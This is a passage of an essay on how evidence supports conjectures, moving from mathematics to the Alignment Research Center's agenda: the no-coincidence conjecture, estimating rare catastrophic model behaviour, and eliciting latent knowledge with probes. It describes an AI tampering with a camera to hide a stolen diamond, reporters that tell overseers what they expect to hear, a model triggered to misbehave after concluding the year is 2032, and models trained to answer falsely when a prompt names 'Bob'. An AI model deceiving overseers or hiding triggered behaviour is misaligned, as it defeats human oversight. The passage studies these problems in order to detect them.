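The mathematician Igor Pak raises a more general worry in *What if they are all wrong?* (2020). Mathematicians usually call a conjecture interesting because of what it would imply, and Pak points out that they also treat its implications as evidence that it is true. They argue that it holds in some special cases and would imply other conjectures, which people believe because those hold in some special cases too. A whole family of conjectures could then look well supported when the only evidence is special cases, and all of them could be wrong. Pak also asks whether having many consequences should count against a conjecture, as a sign that it is too strong.

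Pak's example was the Baum–Connes conjecture, which links topology with the algebra of groups. A 123-page survey had defended the conjecture as interesting by appealing to a "feeling of unity of mathematics". In October 2026 OpenAI's model refuted the version without coefficients and the Kadison–Kaplansky conjecture, which Baum–Connes implies.

Probability theory partly supports Pak's view, since a conjecture A can't be more probable than anything it implies. Someone who gives ten unproved consequences of A a credence of 0.95 each, and treats them as independent, can't consistently give A more than 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. Discovering that A implies another conjecture doesn't by itself add support for A.

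*Proving* a consequence of a conjecture does add support, and this is the best reply to Pak. Gowers recounts Peter Sarnak's 2012 point that many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis had since been proved without using it. Suppose ten consequences each had a 0.8 chance of being true even if the hypothesis were false, and these chances were independent. Proving all ten would then multiply the hypothesis's odds by about 9. That figure is generous, because people tend to prove the easier and weaker consequences first, and those were probably true anyway. But this support comes from outside the family of conjectures, unlike the feeling of unity described in the Baum–Connes survey.

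Strong conjectures can also turn out to be true. The local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim about how sharply waves can focus, implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture about the space needed to turn a needle. It therefore looked suspiciously strong by Pak's test, but OpenAI's models proved it in October 2026. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had already independently proved one of its consequences, the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions.

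Pak is willing to build on unproved claims when they are stated explicitly. In *Positivity of Schubert Coefficients*, Pak and Robichaux (2024) prove a result in algebraic combinatorics "based on two standard assumptions". The implication is a theorem even if the assumptions are false, and readers can work out how confident to be in the result from their confidence in the assumptions. Someone who gives each assumption a credence of 0.9 and treats them as independent should give the result a credence of at least 0.81.

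## From mathematics to neural networks: does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

Mathematicians eventually explained why the first counterexample to Pólya's conjecture is so large, and why e<sup>π√163</sup> has twelve 9s right after its decimal point. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects surprising behaviour in neural networks to have explanations too, and has built its research program on that expectation. ARC's program is the clearest case of an alignment agenda based on the experience of mathematicians.

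### Coincidences and circuits

Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that a seemingly outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a property of π that explained it. The reason need not be a proof. When primes are counted up to a given number, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave 1. The Alignment Research Center points out that mathematicians understand why, although their proof assumes strong, unproven forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

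The principle differs from enumerative induction. Someone reasoning by induction from an excess of 3s in the first million digits would predict that the excess continues. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, and the reason might show that the excess soon stops.

The center's formal version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, is about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that anyone with the output can work out the input. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

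The case n = 20 shows how surprising this is. About 1.1 trillion of the 60-bit inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million of them to do so. The probability that none do is roughly 1 in 10<sup>455,000</sup>. The center suggests building random circuits from n<sup>2</sup> layers of n small gates, and for n = 20 there are fewer than 10<sup>70,000</sup> of these, so we would not expect even one to have property P by chance alone. Yet some circuits do have it, such as the one that flips every bit, so that inputs ending in zeros give outputs ending in ones.

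The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has property P, there is a short explanation for it. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that accepts any circuit with property P when given the right advice string, whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. The program must also reject 99% of random circuits, whatever advice string it is given.

The 99% requirement allows the program to make some errors. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no pattern. By the same sort of estimate, it has property P with a probability of about 37%. The program has no quick way to tell which of these circuits have the property, so it has to accept them all, including the 63% that don't. Such circuits are rare, so the program can still meet the 99% requirement.

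If the 99% were 100%, the program could never accept a circuit without property P, so the advice string would amount to a proof. Proving that *no* input does something is a typical coNP problem, and the center shows that proving property P is as hard as any coNP problem. Short proofs of property P would therefore give short proofs for every coNP problem, so NP would equal coNP.

The center rejected an earlier version of the conjecture, in which each circuit had a single output bit and the surprising property was that this bit was always 1. A checking program could have handled that version by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without identifying any reason for the property.

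A refutation might lead the center to change direction. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson add, in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, that it would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common, and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. But a refutation would be extremely hard to get. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true (given that property P is rare), so refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. The center also suspects that the conjecture is unprovable if true, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. Anyone deciding whether to believe it will therefore have to rely on indirect evidence for a long time.

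### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 the center has concentrated on a claim that is easier to test and that starts from a practical problem. A developer can estimate how often a model does something catastrophic by running it on random inputs, but if the rate is one in a billion, a hundred million runs will probably not include a single case. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032.

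Someone who understood the model's internals might need far fewer runs to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating this probability directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million.

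The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network design there is an estimator that takes a network's parameters, an explanation of that network and a tolerance ε, and estimates the network's average output. It meets three conditions:

- **Running time:** it takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε<sup>2</sup> times.
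- **Error:** its average squared error is at most ε<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε<sup>2</sup> random samples would give.
- **Method:** it is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the structure of the computation and never assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs would take. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25, so the estimate should typically be within about 0.005 of the truth.

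The explanation can be about as long as the list of parameters, and it doesn't have to be understandable to people. As described so far, it could just state the answer. To prevent this, the center divides the input into a context and a remainder, and asks for the average output over the remainder, given a randomly chosen context. With enough contexts, the explanation is too short to list all the answers.

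Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton says that the center's researchers can confidently tell whether most algorithms are mechanistic, but not yet in a way outsiders can check. A mechanistic estimator may run the network on some inputs, even random ones, as long as it draws no conclusions from them about other inputs.

The center argues for the principle on the grounds that blind search shouldn't beat informed search. Suppose that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple heuristic predicts 50%. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, which happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An estimator given this fact can check all 1,024 and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can check those and assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error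 is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler with 512 runs.

### Averaging the Liouville function

A problem about whole numbers illustrates the difference between the two methods. The Liouville function is +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd count. The sum of its values up to n is L(n), the running total from Pólya's conjecture. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers how to estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup> (about 1.07 billion).

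A sampler checks m numbers and divides the sum of their values by m, which assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator instead presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values for different numbers are uncorrelated. Its estimate therefore starts at 0, and checking one number gives no information about the others. After m checks, it divides the same sum by 2<sup>30</sup>.

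The values for the first million numbers add up to −530. Dividing by a million gives an estimate of −0.00053, while the mechanistic estimate divides by 2<sup>30</sup> and gives −0.0000005. Since the running total L(n) is typically around −0.68√n, the true average over all 2<sup>30</sup> numbers is probably near −0.00002. The mechanistic estimate is therefore wrong by about 0.00002, and the other by about 25 times as much. Drawing the million numbers at random wouldn't help, because the typical error would be about 0.001. Getting the error down to 0.00002 would take about 2.5 billion random draws, more than twice as many as there are numbers to check.

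The mechanistic estimator does so well because its presumptions are nearly right. If 60% of numbers had an even count of prime factors, sampling would reveal this within a few hundred checks, while the mechanistic estimator would still give an answer close to 0 after a million. The center responds that a 60% share would have a reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice. The −0.68, which comes from the theory of the zeta function, is a small example of such advice. An estimator that had it could start from −0.00002 instead of 0.

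Mathematicians have proved that the values average to zero in the long run. The center wrote that the lack of correlation would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis implies only that L(n) grows barely faster than √n, as a sum of uncorrelated signs would. That is enough for this estimate, but it doesn't settle whether the values for neighbouring numbers are correlated.

The center's response also makes the principle hard to refute with examples, because its researchers can blame any bad estimate on missing advice. They claim only that when a heuristic argument fails, a better one would explain the failure. The principle becomes testable when someone has to produce the advice and use it to outperform sampling.

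### What random networks show

The Alignment Research Center's first success was an algorithm for estimating what share of all directions lies inside every one of k randomly chosen half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The algorithm adds one half-space at a time. After each step, it replaces the exact description of the region with the closest simple polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly. It competes with sampling in theory and in practice. Similar methods estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula, and the center has since extended them to a broader class of problems.

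*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) did the same for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The weights are random, and the inputs follow a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the known statistics of the inputs (means, correlations and higher-order quantities called cumulants) and uses the weights to calculate these statistics after each layer, without running any input through the network.

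Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their algorithm needs only about 1/n of the computing time that sampling takes to reach the same high accuracy on a network of width n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with a more common activation function and a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they fell behind sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%.

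Dunbar and Aaronson examine when a wide random network behaves like a random function, which matters because a coincidence is surprising only relative to a baseline. They track the correlation between the network's outputs for two different inputs from layer to layer. The correlation shrinks towards zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, doesn't average zero, so two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. If a constant is subtracted from ReLU so that it averages zero, a correlation of 0.5 instead falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. So if a deep ReLU network gives similar outputs for many different inputs, the similarity needs no special explanation.

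Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a neural-network version of property P, which holds when none of the 2<sup>n</sup> inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. It would not be an outrageous coincidence for a random network to have this property. Each input has a 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none. Their conjecture needs a rarer property, such as no input making a fixed half of the output numbers negative. The expected number of inputs that do this is 2<sup>n/2</sup>, so having none would be astronomically unlikely.

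### From random networks to trained ones

For half-spaces and random MLPs, the explanation that the principle calls for is empty. The estimator needs no advice because random weights have no special structure. These results show that mechanistic methods can handle randomness efficiently, which many people would not have expected because sampling is the standard tool for such problems. They do not test whether a trained network has an explanation of manageable length, or whether anyone could find it.

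So these results should raise confidence in the claim about trained networks only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had a probability of 0.9 if the principle holds for trained networks and 0.6 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a credence of 0.3 to 0.39. A success on a trained network might have a probability of 0.4 if the principle holds and 0.04 if it doesn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 10, which would raise the same credence to 0.81.

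There is less evidence on training, and it is less encouraging. The center made what it called substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the second layer of weights. Tracking low-order cumulants no longer works for these networks, because training can make the high-order cumulants the largest. The center found a way to include the necessary information in the explanation, and believed that an algorithm could collect it during training. In 2025 it was still looking for an efficient way to turn that information into an estimate.

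Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the method may lose accuracy as the network moves away from its random starting point. If so, this happens even in a network with eight units per layer.

Small language models have been difficult too. Hilton describes tests of methods for estimating how often models of one to four layers would rank a particular unlikely word first. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method had a budget of about 100,000 runs. The best method that used the model's internals beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects for this. The internals-based method used only the last layer, so the result is weak evidence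 about what a fuller analysis could achieve. But the strongest forms of the principle require mechanistic estimates to match *any* sampling method, including importance sampling.

The simplest trained networks may be the best test, because a failure to explain them can't be blamed on their size. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One has 432 parameters, and the center would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on that network or on most of the other larger ones. Later in 2026, its executive director, Christiano, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the center could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

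Random networks also pose unsolved problems. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that the Alignment Research Center's methods break down as networks get deeper. The center has opened the problem to a public contest that allows any method, including sampling. It strongly expects the best algorithms to be mechanistic, and because the contest could prove it wrong, this is a more severe test than problems the center chooses itself. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the center, calls random networks the base case and trained ones "remarkably hard".

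### Christiano's two bets

Christiano says that the plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a network's behaviour, a similar search can produce the explanation. He gives the second bet less than a 50% chance. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which also include handling real-world data, before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

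These figures are consistent. If "very likely" means 0.9 and the second bet has a probability of 0.4 given the first, both succeed with probability 0.36. An overall chance of 10% then implies a probability of about 0.28 that everything else succeeds, including meeting the deadline, given that both bets do. A reader who was persuaded of the no-coincidence principle and didn't consider the other steps might be far more confident in the agenda than the person who runs it.

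Mathematical history also supports the first bet better than the second. Mathematicians have explained many patterns, which supports the first. The second depends on how much more work it takes to explain a pattern than to discover it, and the difference can be large. In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196,884, a number from the theory of modular functions, is one more than 196,883, a number from the theory of a huge symmetry group called the Monster. Noticing this took a moment, but Richard Borcherds didn't prove the connection behind it until 1992. A delay like that hardly matters in mathematics. But if explaining a network took 100 times as much computation as training it, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to explain.

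The center's "train and explain" version of its principle includes this requirement. A second algorithm uses the training run to build the explanation as training proceeds, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. The center thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify doubling the total computing time. None of its published results on random networks bears on whether such an algorithm exists, because those networks contained nothing to explain.

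### How good is the mathematical record?

Christiano writes that when a computational experiment has surprised people, "in essentially every case" they have eventually understood the result. That may be true of the cases people remember, but mathematicians prefer to study questions that look answerable, and a pattern that goes unexplained for years is less likely to appear in a paper or a textbook.

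This selection can make explanations look much more common than they are. Suppose mathematicians came across 1,000 surprising patterns and could explain 700 of them. If 90% of the explained patterns and 5% of the unexplained ones became well known, the record would contain 630 explained patterns and 15 unexplained ones. It would look as if mathematicians could explain 98% of surprising patterns, when they could explain only 70%. The word "eventually" adds to the problem, since it allows people to count any unexplained pattern as one they haven't explained yet.

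Patterns that were famous before anyone could explain them are better evidence. Examples include McKay's observation and the tendency of li(x) to exceed the prime count. A list that somebody else compiled, such as the Wikipedia list of unsolved problems that Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled, is even better. Their figure of more than 75% is a good result, though well short of "essentially every case".

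David Matolcsi, who worked at the center until January 2025, describes one awkward exception. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that one exists for every size divisible by 4, but the center's researchers could find no simple argument for this. They are therefore committed to thinking that the conjecture is either false or true for a simple reason nobody has found.

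The researchers have also tried to avoid selecting interesting cases by randomly sampling small reversible circuits that have property P. They report that the structure responsible for P was very obvious. This is the right kind of sample, but its weakness is that small circuits have little room for a complicated reason.

Most patterns that mathematicians study come from objects with short definitions, such as the primes, whereas a large language model has perhaps a trillion parameters shaped by an enormous amount of text. Christiano considers this a difference of quantity rather than kind. That seems plausible for whether an explanation exists, but much less so for whether finding it is practical.

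### Facts without a shorter reason

Some critics think that many mathematical facts are true for no reason. They appeal to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the quickest way to learn what many simple systems will do is to run them. If an arbitrary program is still running after 15,000 steps, there may be no explanation beyond the steps themselves.

The center's researchers reply that the principle covers only facts too unlikely to turn up by chance among all the facts that could be stated as briefly. If each of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits describes an event with a 1% chance of happening, about ten of those events will happen, and none of them needs an explanation. Property P is different because its probability is far smaller than one divided by the number of circuits.

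Christiano accepts that a network's behaviour includes an exponential amount of unstructured detail, which estimators would capture gradually as they used more computing time. But random weights would almost never achieve the network's overall performance, so irreducibility is a weak objection to the claim that this performance has an explanation, though it suggests that we should not expect a short one.

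Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an explanation. A training procedure might try a billion random networks and keep the one with the most extreme average output. The average would then be extreme only because the procedure searched for it. The Alignment Research Center allows an explanation to assert this without proof, and the estimator has to accept the assertion. Allowing such explanations makes it more likely that every network has one, but an explanation then reveals less about how the network works.

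### Obfuscated networks

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite any program so that no fast analysis could reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. Someone could do this to a neural network, which might make a harmful behaviour hidden inside it impossible to find from the weights.

This threatens the second of Christiano's bets but not the first, because an obfuscated network still has an explanation, namely the program it came from and how that program was scrambled. The Alignment Research Center agrees that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

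That plan limits where the method could be used. Matolcsi points out that companies often build a new model by further training an old one. If nobody recorded the original training run, the center might have to ask the company to start from scratch. The plan also needs an algorithm that can recognise structure as it forms. The center says that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

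### Facts learned from data

Matolcsi's main objection concerns what he calls empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote that in its training data. Their reasons for writing it come from American politics and can't be found in the network's weights, so some of what a network does has to be accepted as brute fact. But then someone could also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, and that regularity could conceal deception.

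Drawing the line in the other direction is also risky. A model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. An explanation-finding algorithm that gets credit for deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety.

When Matolcsi worked at the center, its researchers expected to treat even some logical facts as brute, such as the value of a queen in chess. They now hold that everything about a pure computation has an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world can be brute. If so, it should be possible to calculate how much losing its queen hurts a chess program, and to do so more accurately than by playing the games. For data from the world, they would look for the simplest set of facts from which the network's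 performance follows. "The model always behaves well" would not qualify, because as a fact about the data it is about as complicated as the model itself.

The Alignment Research Center argues for treating the world and the model differently because training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimized the world in that way, unless someone has tampered with the data. Sampling is therefore an acceptable way to learn how often users ask for help with homework, but not how often the model deceives them.

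This draws a clearer line than the one Matolcsi criticised, but it is still a plan. The center has spent very little time on real data, and it would first have to explain networks that do purely computational tasks. Matolcsi left because he had become very skeptical. He put the chance that the ambitious plan works at about zero, while by his account his colleagues usually said 10–20%. They all knew the same results, so they disagreed about how far the mathematical record applies to neural networks.

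The two sides largely agree about what evidence would matter. Matolcsi wrote that a method that could explain several small networks trained on different tasks would greatly surprise him and give him hope for realistic cases. Christiano would consider explaining the *AlgZoo* networks a huge milestone. He also thinks that if the center is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

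## Eliciting latent knowledge: failed refutations, failed solutions and probe experiments

The Alignment Research Center sought explanations of neural networks partly because it hoped to use them on an earlier problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Since 2021 people have proposed many solutions to ELK, but nobody has shown that any of them works in every case. People have also looked for a general reason why no solution could work, but have found only a partial one. Experimenters have had some success extracting correct answers from models that were giving false ones. These results bear on different versions of the hypothesis that ELK can be solved, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one version for evidence for another.

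### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano and colleagues imagine a diamond guarded by a vault so complicated that only an AI can operate it. The AI considers many sequences of actions, and for each one a predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. The AI then carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people, which may end with a convincing fake in the diamond's place.

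To catch this, developers would add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions about the diamond. They want training to produce a direct translator, which looks up the predictor's representation of where the diamond is, rather than a human simulator, which needs only the forecast video.

Both reporters match the correct labels, so those labels don't favor either one. But if people mislabel 20 of 10,000 training scenes, the human simulator still matches every label, while the direct translator appears to make 20 mistakes. Labeling errors therefore favor the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

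Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a predictor "knows", but they concentrate on clear cases. Suppose a thief steals a diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip must be keeping track of the screen. If its reporter still answers that the diamond is safe, the answer is wrong even though the network contains the information needed to correct it.

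### Strategies and counterexamples

In the game between builder and breaker, the builder first proposes to train the reporter on easy scenes and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. The breaker replies with the human simulator. To make this concrete, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities) but use different variables. The person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has one for what occupies each point in space. Real neural networks needn't work like this, but the strategy is meant to work even in the worst case, so one conceivable failure is enough to defeat it.

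The builder might next take labels from the person operating the vault instead of a person watching. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that people could find, and the operator exploits flaw 9. A watcher who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates this watcher will describe the scene incorrectly. But a reporter that imitates a tireless watcher, who checks all 100 flaws, will describe it correctly. That reporter fails only when the AI exploits a flaw that no person understands, and no training label covers such a case.

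Another strategy is to penalize complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator only has to locate a few concepts. The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. Translation then becomes more complicated while the model of a person stays the same size, so the human simulator eventually becomes simpler than the translator. Penalties for slow reporters, or for reporters that give inconsistent answers across different scenes, have related problems. But Christiano and colleagues thought their case against the consistency penalty was "very far from watertight", and that some consistency check might make honesty require much less computation than deception.

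The breaker's counterexamples are informal arguments that a bad reporter could exist. Christiano and colleagues compare them to a proof that a mathematician leaves informal but could make precise if challenged. Most of the counterexamples depend on the assumption that imitating a person can be much simpler or faster than translating. If someone showed that this is never true in trained networks, many of the defeated strategies would become viable again.

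### How confident the researchers were

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave "perhaps a 50% chance" that ELK can be solved in the worst case. His main reason was experience with the game. At first, it had seemed difficult to find any training objective that favored the direct translator. Once several techniques could handle the simplest version of the problem, it was no longer clear that there was a fundamental obstacle rather than many separate technical ones. He also had a more basic intuition that the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so it shouldn't be forced to give a wrong answer.

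A few months later Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center put the chance of a full worst-case solution at "maybe 1/3rd". The center had by then spent about nine months on ELK. Xu thought the center had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" solution but had not found anything like a core obstruction.

By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center had a different plan, which it describes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The plan was to find the reason the diamond appears on camera in the training scenes, then check whether the same reason applies in a new scene. Normally the picture is stable because light keeps reflecting off an undisturbed diamond, but after a theft it is stable because the thief made a careful copy. The plan works only if a fast procedure can tell such mechanisms apart.

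The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses a test for prime numbers to illustrate how this could fail. In the Fermat test, you pick a number a smaller than n, raise it to the power n, and divide by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So primes and Carmichael numbers pass the same test for different reasons.

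A stronger test distinguishes 561 from a prime. Dividing 2<sup>280</sup> by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2<sup>140</sup> by 561 leaves 67, so 67 squared also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 would do this among the numbers from 1 to 560. But mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they found good stronger tests in the 1970s. Training might similarly produce a good predictor whose mechanisms no one can tell apart.

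The center knew of no counterexample to the claim that any two clearly distinct mechanisms can be told apart quickly. It treated this as weak evidence, partly because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to search for a counterexample. It guessed there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the claim is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

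The 50% and 33% figures come from different people, and the 20% is about a general claim covering all mechanisms, so the three figures don't show a steady loss of confidence in ELK. If the general claim is false, tampering might still be recognizable for some more specific reason. The center also lists other approaches for that case, such as making it harder to tamper with the sensors than to protect the diamond.

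### What 197 failed entries show

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ELK strategies. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could qualify for a prize without solving ELK if it survived all the published counterexamples, so that refuting it would require a new one. The center later supplied counterexamples for each of the main types of entry.

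These failures can make it less probable that a solution exists, though they can't rule one out. For example, we might start with 50% credence that a solution exists and assume that, if one does, each entry had an independent 1% chance of being one. All 197 would then fail with probability 0.99<sup>197</sup>, or about 0.14. If no solution exists, they were certain to fail. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.14, and the credence drops to about 12%.

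That is a very large drop for a contest that lasted a few weeks, and most of it comes from assuming that the entries are independent. The center wrote that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the entries would converge. Of the 29 prizewinning entries it lists by name, 16 shared the basic idea of rewarding the reporter for answers that help another AI with some task. If the 197 entries amount to ten distinct ideas, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.90, and the credence falls only to about 47%. The center's write-up sorts the entries into nine main families and seven smaller ones. Counting those as sixteen ideas gives 46%.

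| Independent attempts | Probability that all fail if ELK is solvable | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 197 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 47% |

The 1% is also invented, and using one figure for every attempt ignores the possibility that a solution is either easy or very hard to find. Suppose that, if ELK is solvable, it is equally likely that every attempt has a 2% chance of success or that every attempt has a 0.01% chance. The average is still about 1%. Even if all 197 entries were independent, their failure would lower the credence in solvability only to about 33%. The credence in an easily found solution would fall from 25% to 0.6%, while the credence in a hard one would rise from 25% to 33%. This fits Xu's judgement that the center had mostly excluded a simple trick but not a solution.

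The same calculation applies to the failure to find a general obstruction. Suppose that, if ELK were unsolvable, the center's researchers would have had a 20% chance of finding a clear reason within their first nine months. Not finding one then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, in favor of solvability, which raises the probability that ELK is solvable from 47% to 53%. On these figures, the failed solutions and failed refutations roughly cancel, so someone who started at even odds should still be close to even.

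The theorem by Friedl, Ward and colleagues is a partial obstruction because it concerns only strategies that train solely on a model's behaviour. The contest rules had already stated that better data would probably not be enough and that entrants would need to "open up the black box". Anyone who shared that suspicion already thought purely behavioural strategies were unlikely to work, so the theorem should only slightly lower their overall credence that the problem is solvable.

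ELK also differs from most existence claims in what would count as success. A fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem could come with a proof that it always works, whereas a strategy wins the builder's game if people try hard to think of a counterexample and can't. Christiano and colleagues would say that such a strategy appears to work on paper and is ready to be tested in practice. Even a celebrated solution might therefore rest on failed refutations, and confidence in it would need the same discount for people having all tried the same things.

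### Reading answers from activations

Experimenters have approached the problem with probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. The best-known early method is contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and three colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts from a question such as "Is 7 + 5 = 12?" and records the activations once with "Yes" added and once with "No" added. It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions probabilities that add up to about 1, with neither close to one half. The search doesn't use the correct answers. Across ten varied datasets, the method did better than asking the model directly.

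Other things besides truth have the property that the method looks for. If a character in the prompt has an opinion about every question, then the character also agrees with exactly one version of each. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this failure in 2023, when the method picked out a character's opinion instead of the correct answer. What a person would believe is usually just as consistent, so a human simulator could pass the same check, as Christiano and colleagues had expected of consistency checks in general.

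Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that give false answers in known circumstances. They took eight language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 altered models. They trained each copy to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the faulty rule counts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

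They then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones, which is a small version of the vault problem. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could be tracking either. The two differ on Bob's questions, where the probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the hardest questions, a probe trained to match Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe recovered 75% of the difference, for a score of about 0.79. The percentage recovered varied widely between datasets. It was only 40% on a set of science questions but 92% on two other datasets.

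Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when it used only Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when Mallen and colleagues ran it as its inventors intended, on a mixture of all the questions. Even the 15% needs careful interpretation, because the method finds a direction but doesn't determine which end means "true". Researchers use some correct answers to decide, and Fabien Roger found in 2023 that this step alone can make some probes with random weights look accurate. Mallen and colleagues therefore compared their results with ten million random probes.

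They also tried to detect when a model was answering as Bob, without recovering the right answer. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. A 2025 follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many more kinds of detector and found that they worked well on some tasks but not all.

### Less convenient data

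Canavan and colleagues, working with Anthropic, suspected that earlier datasets had made these methods look better than they are. They tested probes and prompting methods on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B after removing some of the features that made the task easier.

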